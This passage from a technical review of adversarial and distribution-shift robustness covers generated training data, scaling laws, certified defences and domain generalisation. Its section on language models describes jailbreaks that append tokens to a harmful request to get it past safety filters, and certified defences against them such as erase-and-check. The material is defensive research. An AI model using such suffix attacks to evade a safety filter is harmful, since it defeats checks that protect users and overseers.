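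The additional examples don't need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that, for the same two clouds, one labelled example is sufficient given enough unlabelled ones. The unlabelled points reveal the line through the two centres, and the single label identifies which centre belongs to which class. The divergence term in TRADES can use unlabelled data directly.

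### From extra photographs to generated images

The table shows how more data affected robustness on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Its entries are selected from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. The networks are all WideResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, and their names give depth and width.

| Year | Images added to the CIFAR-10 training set | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
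|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2020 | None | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 2020 | Extra photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The four middle rows use the same network. Extra photographs raised its robust accuracy by almost nine points, and generated images did the same without any new photographs. The 2023 result was another 4.6 points higher, with half as many generated images from a better generator. These generators are diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into new images step by step.

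This works surprisingly well given that the generator was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and cannot add facts about the world that those images lack. But it can supply endless variations, which an adversarially trained network cannot memorise. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the share of generated images in training. Their model's robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 56.85% with no generated images, 71.29% with equal shares of real and generated images, a peak of 73.77% with 90% generated images, and 73.56% with only generated images.

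The model was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how all the patches relate to one another. Earlier transformers had done worse than WideResNets on small datasets, probably because they overfit more easily. With 50 million generated images, transformers did better. The largest reached 72.17% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 training passes and about 75% after 10,000, so a good part of the result came from long training.

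### Scaling laws and the predicted ceiling

The 73.71% in the table comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who also estimated how far more data and compute could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

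$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A, B, α, β and E come from the fit. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. In the full version, B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones, and less realistic images lead to a higher final loss.

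The formula helps divide a compute budget between network size and data. With good images, the two should grow at about the same rate, and by this standard the 2023 record holder was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute on a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and reached 71.59%, compared with the record holder's 70.69%.

Under the formula, robust accuracy would reach only about 90% even with unlimited compute and perfect generated images. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This estimate extrapolates the fitted curve to roughly a billion times the compute the study's best model needed, and it rests on one family of networks. Wu and colleagues got past 73.71% with fewer and poorer generated images, so a better architecture can shift the curve.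 Even so, enlarging WideResNets does not seem to be a practical way to reach human performance on this benchmark.

The comparison with people came from a small experiment. AutoAttack had fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the research team tried to label the altered versions. On average they got about 64% right. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

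Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the attack had made 727 of the images invalid, meaning that they no longer showed a recognisable example of their label. They based this on the team's answers and those of the language model GPT-4. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, for example because a horse now looked like something else. A budget of 8/255 can therefore invalidate such small images, and no classifier can be expected to score 100%.

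Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Both rise by about six points, so the gap stays at 17 points. Invalid images may therefore explain the ceiling, but not why the network is so far below it. The human estimate is also on the high side, because the attacks targeted the network and nobody searched for the changes that would best fool a person.

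### Learning from a diffusion model's internal representations

If generated images carry useful knowledge from the diffusion model into the classifier, there may be a more direct route. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, used the activations inside the diffusion model, which are the numbers its middle layers compute while it removes noise. A simple classifier built on these activations was somewhat more robust to small changes than an ordinary network, although far less robust than an adversarially trained one. Their method adds a term to the TRADES loss:

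$$L = L_{\text{TRADES}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(g(h(x+\delta)),\; r(x)\big)$$

Here h(x+δ) is the classifier's internal representation of the attacked image, and r(x) is the diffusion model's representation of the original image with a little noise added. A small extra network g translates from one to the other. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, so training pulls the classifier's representation of an attacked image towards the diffusion model's representation of the original. The diffusion model stays fixed during training, and the finished classifier doesn't need it.

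Without generated images, the method raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.27% to 57.71% and clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%. With 1 to 50 million generated images, it raised robust accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points. The smaller gain makes sense because the method and the generated images draw on the same diffusion model. Gains on ImageNet ranged from 0.7 to 2.4 points.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came simply from using a network that had seen noisy images. They trained the same kind of encoder to classify noisy images and used it in place of the diffusion model. With a million generated images, the swap lowered robust accuracy from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the result with no added term, so learning to generate images seems to matter. The results also raise doubt about researchers' most common explanation for why generated images help, which is their quality.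 Huang and colleagues suggest that quality may not be the main factor and point to earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones.

### The best results on CIFAR-10

The model ranked most robust on CIFAR-10 differs between lists. Among catalogued models ranked by AutoAttack alone, the top one is a network from Bartoldson and colleagues with MeanSparse added, which has 93.60% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. MeanSparse is an operation that researchers insert into a finished network to suppress small variations in its internal features.

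RobustBench also records results from attacks that account for the added operation. These lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%, so the operation brought no demonstrated gain. A second MeanSparse model also fell, from 72.08% to 68.94%, which is below the 71.07% of the network it modifies. RobustBench therefore ranks the original 73.71% network first, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it as first.

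The leaderboard has no entries from after 2024. It does not include Wu and colleagues' transformer, whose reported 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy would put it first. Huang and colleagues reached 72.03% with a smaller transformer in 2026. The best robust accuracy is about 74% to 75%, and progress has slowed considerably since the gains from generated images in 2021 to 2023.

### The price in clean accuracy

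A robust model's clean accuracy is hard to interpret unless we know what an ordinary model achieves on the same task, and papers on robustness seldom give that figure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from RobustBench, in four settings, with the best ordinary model for each dataset and with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. The table shows how many points lower the robust models' clean accuracy was on average. The last column covers only the models for which Bunzel found a figure for exactly the same architecture.

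| Setting | Models | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind a matched network | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The comparison with the best ordinary model doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because that model often has a newer architecture or learned from huge additional collections of images. The matched comparison comes closer, but 94 of its 184 matches are proxies, for which Bunzel used a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. For WideResNet-70-16, for instance, he used the smaller WideResNet-40-8. If the larger network would do better with ordinary training,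 the true loss in accuracy is greater than the table shows. On CIFAR-100, dropping the proxies changes the gap by 3.5 points and leaves only ten models.

The averages also include models from as early as 2018. The ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 are on average 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model, about half the average gap for all 98. On CIFAR-100 the top ten are still 21 points behind, so the small gap on CIFAR-10 is probably weak evidence about harder tasks.

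### Explanations of the remaining gap

Lack of data has the best experimental support as a cause, because adding training images without changing the architecture raised robust accuracy by about nine points. It doesn't explain why networks need so many images, or why networks trained on 300 million generated images are still 17 points behind people.

An influential account from 2019 attributes the problem to non-robust features, which are predictive patterns that people cannot see and that an attacker can therefore alter unnoticed. Consistent with this, robust networks depend less on fine detail than ordinary networks do, and attacks that fool them sometimes produce pictures that also fool people, which suggests that robust networks use more of the features people use. However, the account mainly explains why ordinary training produces fragile networks. Adversarial training already penalises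 reliance on non-robust features, yet the network that Schmidt and colleagues trained this way still lost 50 points between training and test images.

Others attribute the gap to an unavoidable trade-off with clean accuracy. Bunzel cites a 2019 theoretical analysis that found the trade-off to be inherent, and in his own figures nearly every robust model loses some clean accuracy. But the trade-off does not seem fixed. Between 2018 and 2024, the best clean and robust accuracies on RobustBench rose together, and adding photographs to the same network in 2020 improved both. The transformer of Wu and colleagues has a higher clean accuracy than the leaderboard's ordinarily trained WideResNet, which scores 94.78% on clean images and zero under attack.

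For any one model and dataset, developers still have to choose how much weight to give robustness against clean accuracy. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight of the robustness term in TRADES from 3 to 6, clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points and robust accuracy by 0.6. Invalid images limit robust accuracy too, but they account for perhaps 10 of the 26 points by which the best WideResNet falls short of 100%. More data and better architectures have improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy so much that it cannot be the main explanation for the rest of the gap.

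Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric account. They look at all the possible images that a network assigns to one class, such as "cat", with a probability above 90%. To sample from this set, they start with random noise and adjust it step by step until the network is that confident. They then estimate in how many directions the samples spread out, using the participation ratio:

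$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots + \lambda_D^2}$$

D is the number of input values, and each λ is the variance of the samples along one direction. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class had an estimated dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Volume grows exponentially with dimension, so the network classifies vastly more images as cats than a person would, and nearly all of them look like noise. Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment. Because the set of images classified as cats fills almost the whole space of images, it lies close to every photograph of a dog, and a small change to the photograph is enough to make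 the network classify it as a cat. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the squared distance from a random image to the set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rose to the maximum.

The account implies that more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and this held across 18 networks. The most robust networks had ratios of around 250, still far above that of photographs. In a few classes with ratios near 100, adjusting random noise produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

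These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because of how the sampling works. Random noise varies in all 3,072 directions. If a fragile network needs only a tiny adjustment before it classifies noise as a cat, the samples remain almost pure noise and the ratio is near its maximum. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect how easily the network is fooled. The 90% threshold also complicates comparisons, because robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% probability to their correct answers on test images, so most real photographs fall outside the set.

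One of the networks fits the account poorly, because it had a robust accuracy of 43% even though its ratios ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000, depending on the class. Evidently a network can become much more robust while its sets remain very large. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce this dimension, so we can't tell from these results whether a lower dimension causes robustness or is a side effect of adversarial training. A direct test would be to train a network to shrink these sets, with the data and architecture unchanged, and see whether its robust accuracy rises.

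## When can robustness be proved instead of measured?

A better attack could lower any of the robust accuracies reported so far. A certificate removes this doubt for a given input, because it is a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's output. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for the stated budget. It can be lower than the true robust accuracy but not higher, since a method may fail to find a proof for a robust input. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

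A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, as Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). If a model labels a dog as a cat, a certificate for that prediction guarantees the same mistake on every nearby image. A certificate also covers only the changes in its threat model, so one for small pixel changes does not cover fog. A model can also be certifiable without being robust. For example, a linear classifier has an exact certificate for every input, but the certified distance may be tiny.

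### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one that comes with certificates. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with a Euclidean length below R can alter the winning label, where

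$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The original classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28.

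To see why this works, picture the noisy copies as a round cloud of points centred on the image. An attacker who moves the image moves the whole cloud by the same amount. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the vote cannot change much. The proof then asks which classifier would lose the most votes. With two classes, it is one with a flat boundary lying directly across the attacker's path, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the image. After a move of length ‖δ‖, the share of copies still on the right side is

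$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This is the formula for R with p_B = 1 − p_A. No real network can lose more votes than this worst case, so the proof works without any knowledge of the network's internals.

If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. If the input moves by 0.3, at least 75% of its noisy copies still get the original label. At 0.64, the guaranteed share falls to 50%. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of length 0.64 could move all 3,072 colour values by about 3/255 each. Covering every change within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74.

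The main drawback of the method is the amount of sampling it requires. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a safe lower limit for p_A. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. The number of samples also limits the radius that the method can certify. Even if every copy gets the same label, the largest radius is about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000.

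More noise allows larger certificates but obscures more of the image. In the ImageNet tests, clean accuracy was 67% with σ at 0.25 and 44% with σ at 1. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula and cuts certification time nearly tenfold. But the formula approximates the network as linear around each input, so its results are weaker evidence than a proof about the network itself.

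Predicting a label without certifying it takes far fewer copies. The classifier abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by changing an image so that the vote is nearly tied. The certificate rules out a wrong label for the changed image, but the user may get no answer.

### Bound propagation and complete verification

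Bound propagation derives a proof from the network's arithmetic. It starts with the range of values the attacker can give each input, then calculates the possible range of every neuron, layer by layer, up to the final score.

Take a network with one input x, which the attacker can set anywhere between −2 and 2. Its two neurons are ReLUs, a common type that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

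$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad \text{score} = h_1 - h_2 + 0.25$$

A positive score means "cat", and the aim is to prove that the score stays positive. The simplest method tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1, so the method guarantees only that the score is at least 0 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.75, which doesn't prove that it stays positive. The bound is too low because it combines h₁ = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, with h₂ = 1, which requires x = 2.

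Linear bounds avoid part of this error by keeping x in the calculation. Over the whole range, h₁ is at least x/4 and h₂ is at most (x + 2)/4. When we subtract the second bound from the first, x cancels out and the score is at least −0.25. This bound is tighter, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove robustness.

A complete verifier can settle the matter by splitting the problem according to which neurons are active:

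- If x is at most 0, both neurons output zero and the score is 0.25.
- If x is between 0 and 1, only h₁ is active and the score is x + 0.25.
- If x is between 1 and 2, both are active and the score is 1.25.

The score never drops below 0.25, so the label is safe. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. But each neuron that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, so 100 such neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Good tools rule out most of these early, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. According to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations by 2019. Researchers still compare verifiers every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen,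 Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 benchmarks.

### Proofs about fog, blur and rotation

Verification needs a precise description of the permitted changes, and no simple formula describes fog on a photograph. Robey and his co-authors instead train a model G, of the kind that can add snow to a street scene, on pairs of original and altered images. A short list of numbers z sets how G alters an image x. The permitted images are all those G can produce from x when the length of z, as a vector, is at most some limit, called the strength. Attaching G to the front of the classifier gives one larger network with z as its input. The verifier must then prove that this network's label stays correct for every permitted z.

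The difficulty is that such generators usually end in sigmoids, smooth S-shaped functions that keep pixel values within range. A CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072 of them, and most verifiers handle only functions made of straight pieces. Robey's solution is counterexample-guided refinement:

1. Replace each sigmoid with the region between two straight lines that enclose it.
2. Ask the verifier for a proof. A proof for this looser network also holds for the real one.
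3. If the verifier returns a counterexample, check it against the real sigmoids. If it satisfies them, the classifier really does fail there.
4. Otherwise, add a bound with one bend that touches the sigmoid at the offending point and excludes the false counterexample, then return to step 2.

This adds detail only where it is needed. For sheared (slanted) MNIST digits, the average strength the verifier could certify was 0.104 with linear bounds alone, 0.139 after splitting on the ReLU neurons and 0.157 with refinement. For fog on CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.219, 0.273 and 0.287. Refinement helped in both cases, but splitting helped more.

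The proofs show which changes a classifier tolerates. For 100 digits that an ordinarily trained network classified correctly, a verifier proved the network robust to brightness changes on 99 at strength 0.1 and on 89 at strength 0.5. For rotation, the number fell from 51 to 1. The verifier had 20 minutes per image, so the network may also be robust on some of the digits without a proof.

Robey also compared tested and certified robustness to shear for several training methods. The tests covered all MNIST test digits, while the proofs covered 500 digits that each classifier already labelled correctly. The proofs were targeted, meaning they ruled out a change to a particular wrong label.

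| Training method | Tested accuracy under shear (%) | Certified at strength 0.05 (%) | Certified at strength 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6 | 73.2 | 62.4 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 78.7 | 91.4 | 37.0 |
| PGD | 79.5 | 91.0 | 73.8 |
| Generated shear images | 96.5 | 97.2 | 86.6 |

Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for patterns that hold across data sources, did about as well as PGD training in the tests but received half as many certificates at strength 0.1. Robey concludes that it is much less robust. That is plausible, but a missing certificate can also mean that the verifier ran out of time.

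The classifiers in these experiments are much smaller than the networks people use in practice. The guarantee also depends on how realistic the generator's images are, since a proof about badly rendered fog doesn't carry over to real fog. A person can look at a counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault.

### The best certified accuracies

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names two leading approaches to certificates for ℓ2 changes, randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance moves the list of scores by at most L times that distance. The winning label is then safe within a radius of

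$$\frac{\text{top score} - \text{runner-up score}}{L\sqrt{2}}.$$

The certificate takes a single run of the network and, unlike smoothing, has no risk of sampling error. Any standard network without attention layers has a Lipschitz constant L, but it is usually unknown and very large. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's top score on a CIFAR-10 image was 10.2 above the runner-up, yet a change of length 0.07 closed the gap. Designers therefore build networks with L = 1 from layers that cannot stretch distances, for example by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length.

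*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design up to two billion parameters. The table compares LipNeXt with BRO, a leading Lipschitz network from 2025. Both CIFAR-10 models used generated training images.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 72/255 (%) | Certified at 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRO (2025) | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
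| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet, BRO (2025) | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt (2026) | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

These figures bound LipNeXt's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under any attack of a given size. For changes of length up to 36/255, its accuracy must lie between 81.7% and 92.7%. For changes up to 108/255, the range widens to between 55.8% and 92.7%, so the certificate leaves the model's accuracy under attack much less certain.

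LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 81.7% and the best empirical result of 74% to 75% are for different perturbation sizes, so they don't show that certified models have overtaken adversarially trained ones. The certified figure is for a radius of 36/255. The empirical record is for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which permits changes up to 1.74 long, about 12 times that radius. At a quarter of the 1.74 length, LipNeXt's certified accuracy has dropped to 55.8%.

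For larger changes, smoothing still looks stronger. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt model has a certified accuracy of 22.4%, while Cohen and colleagues reached 37% with smoothing in 2019, on a sample of 500 images. LipNeXt's deterministic certificate takes far less computation, so the choice depends on whether the user has enough compute for the sampling that smoothing requires.

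More data helps certified training too. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt without generated images, enlarging the model eventually raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, which they attribute to robust overfitting.

Even when a theorem is correct, errors in the program that applies it can produce false certificates. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one certifier that uncovered exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance. A common method of estimating L also approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and every certified radius too large.

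### Why certificates are harder for text

An image certificate relies on the assumption that small changes leave the correct answer the same. In text, the number of edits is a poor measure of which inputs should get the same answer. Inserting "not" into "this mushroom is safe to eat" reverses the meaning, so a model that treats both sentences alike is stable but dangerous. A paraphrase can keep the same meaning and still fall outside any small edit budget.

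The image methods also don't transfer directly to text. Words are discrete, so you can't add a little Gaussian noise to one. Attention, which most language models use to relate words to one another, multiplies parts of the input together and has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have certified simpler text classifiers against a limited number of edits, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

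Smoothing for text deletes or replaces tokens (words or parts of words) at random, an idea that the jailbreak defence SmoothLLM also uses. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) computes certificates for such defences by treating the attack as a knapsack problem, in which the attacker picks the most damaging set of items that fits a fixed budget. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, certify a model against a limited number of changed tokens. They also cut the success rate of gradient-based jailbreaks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, with 94.1% utility on harmless requests. The certificate does not guarantee the 1.2% rate, which was measured in tests.

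### Certified prompt filtering

Deciding whether a prompt is harmful is easier than certifying everything a language model might write. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a certified filter called erase-and-check. It targets jailbreaks in which the attacker adds tokens to a harmful request to make it look safe.

In the simplest version, the attacker adds tokens only at the end of the prompt. The procedure runs an ordinary safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker has added five tokens and d is at least five, one of these versions is the original request. So if the filter catches a harmful request on its own, the procedure will also reject that request with any d or fewer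 tokens added to the end.

The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on harmful prompts that nobody has attacked. That accuracy was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task and tested on 120 harmful prompts. The method causes some extra false alarms, because one mistake on any shortened version blocks a safe prompt. With d at 20, Llama 2 let through 97% of safe prompts and DistilBERT 98%.

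The filter needs many more runs when the added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt. For a 20-token prompt and d = 6, checking the end takes 7 runs, but checking for scattered tokens means trying every way of removing up to six, which takes 60,460. For a 50-token prompt, it would take about 18 million. In the experiments, even with the faster filter, the average time per safe prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two scattered tokens to 28 seconds for six. When tokens were added only at the end, checking a random 30% of the shortened versions caught over 90% of attacked prompts in less than 0.03 seconds each, but this sampling gives up the guarantee.

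The certificate covers only attacks that add at most d tokens to a harmful request that the filter would catch without them. It does not cover reworded requests, longer additions, or instructions hidden in a web page. For hidden instructions, the useful guarantees come from limiting what the agent's tools can do.

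## Can a model be trained to withstand a change in where its data come from?

A classifier can fail without any attacker if its data start coming from a new source. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in real use, includes Camelyon17, a set of about 400,000 small images of tissue from five hospitals. The task is to tell which images show a tumour. In the standard split, described in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), three hospitals supply the training images, a fourth supplies images for tuning and the fifth supplies the test images. The hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so colours and brightness change but the signs of cancer do not. In tests by Robey, an ordinarily trained classifier correctly labelled 73.3% of the images from the test hospital, and the result varied by about ten points between runs.

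Domain generalisation means learning from several domains, such as hospitals, so that a model works on one it has not seen. The easier problem, in which unlabelled images from the new domain are available, is called domain adaptation. Some domain generalisation methods work very well on particular shifts, but none has consistently beaten careful ordinary training. Large pretrained models have raised scores on the older benchmarks more than most specialised methods did.

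### Average risk, worst-domain risk and invariance

The risk of a model f in a domain e, written Rᵉ(f), is its average loss there. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data from all domains and minimises the average loss. A bad result at one small hospital hardly affects that average. The min-max objective instead minimises the risk in the domain where it is highest.

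Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) approximates the worst-case version by giving more weight to training domains with larger errors. It still uses only the training domains, and the hardest of these may be much easier than data from the next hospital.

A third aim is invariance, which means relying only on patterns that predict the label equally well in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for learning an internal representation of the input for which the same final classifier is best in all training domains.

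ColoredMNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits, shows how the three aims differ. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The labels are noisy, so a digit's shape predicts them only 75% of the time. Its colour predicts them 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. A classifier that uses colour therefore has an average training accuracy of 85% and a worst-domain training accuracy of 80%, both higher than the 75% of a classifier that uses shape. As a result, average and worst-domain training both favour colour, which fails in the test domain, and only the invariance objective favours shape.

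*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) reports test-domain accuracy of 27.9% for ERM, 29.0% for group DRO and 69.7% for IRM. Without a warm-up period of ordinary training, IRM reached only 52.5%.

Domains can differ in two main ways. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the label stays the same, as with tissue stains. Under concept shift, the relation itself changes, as with the coloured digits.

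### Learning how domains differ

Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, assume that domains differ only in how they render the same underlying input. A function G(x, e) turns an input x into the version that domain e would produce, for example the same cells with another hospital's stain. If a classifier gives both versions the same label, its loss is the same in every domain. Among such classifiers, the worst-case problem therefore reduces to ordinary training with a constraint:

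$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X),\,Y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x) = f(G(x,e)) \;\text{ for all } e$$

Nobody knows G in advance, so they train an image-translation network on images from the training domains. It separates an image's content, such as the arrangement of cells, from its style, such as colour and brightness. Training the classifier, a method they call MBDG, then repeats these steps:

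1. Split each training image into content and style.
2. Combine the content with a random style to generate a new version of the image.
3. Compute the classification loss on the originals, and the KL divergence between the predictions for the original and the new version.
4. Update the classifier to lower the loss plus λ times the divergence.
5. Raise λ if the divergence is above a small margin, and lower it otherwise.

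The last step uses the same duality method as DALE but limits unstable predictions instead of clean loss. The table gives Robey's results on unseen domains. CORAL matches the average and spread of a network's internal features across domains. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and each style serves once as the unseen domain. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 types of land use.

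| Training method | Camelyon17 (%) | FMoW (%) | PACS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.3 ± 9.9 | 51.3 | 83.0 |
| IRM | 60.9 ± 15.3 | 51.1 | 81.5 |
| CORAL | 59.2 ± 15.1 | 49.6 | 82.6 |
| MBDG | 94.8 ± 0.4 | 52.3 | 85.6 |

The gain of over 21 points on Camelyon17 is unusually large. The translation network G mostly varied colour and brightness on this dataset, which is also how images from different hospitals differ. Replacing G with standard colour and brightness changes also gave strong results, though not quite as good, so a large part of the gain probably comes from requiring predictions to stay stable under such changes. The gain on FMoW was only one point. Its images come from different years and regions, and new kinds of building are harder to imitate by changing an image's style.

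MBDG also did well on the coloured digits, which violate its assumption. It averaged 68.5% over the three domains, compared with 36.7% for ERM and a ceiling of 75%. G had learned to turn a red 5 into a green 5, so the constraint stopped the classifier from using colour. Adding the generated images to the training data without the constraint gave 48.3%, and keeping λ fixed gave 58.1%. If G altered a feature that the label depends on, the constraint would train the classifier to ignore that feature.

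### Minimising a quantile of the risk

Preparing for the worst conceivable hospital can make a model needlessly poor at all the others. Eastwood and colleagues instead treat domains as random draws from some population. They look for a model whose risk stays below a threshold t in at least a fraction α of domains, with t as low as possible:

$$\min_{f,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_e\big[R^e(f) \le t\big] \ge \alpha$$

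The lowest such t is the α-quantile of the model's risk. Setting α to 1 gives the worst-case problem again, and setting it to 0.5 minimises the median risk.

Suppose that three tumour classifiers have the following error rates, in percent, at five hospitals:

| Model | Hospitals 1 to 5 | Mean | 80% quantile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 5, 20, 25 | **11** | 20 | 25 |
| B | 10, 11, 12, 12, 35 | 16 | **12** | 35 |
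| C | 17, 17, 18, 18, 20 | 18 | 18 | **20** |

Each criterion leads to a different choice of model. Model A has the lowest average error, but two hospitals get poor results. Model B has an error of 12% or less at four of the five hospitals, and the quantile is unaffected by how badly it does at the fifth. Model C has the lowest worst-case error, although its error is at least 17% at every hospital.

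A quantile taken directly from the training domains can never exceed the worst of them, yet a new hospital may be worse. The algorithm, called EQRM, therefore smooths the observed risks into a continuous curve with a tail beyond the largest one, then minimises the quantile of that curve. If the curve is a single bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, the quantile is

$$\mu + \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,s.$$

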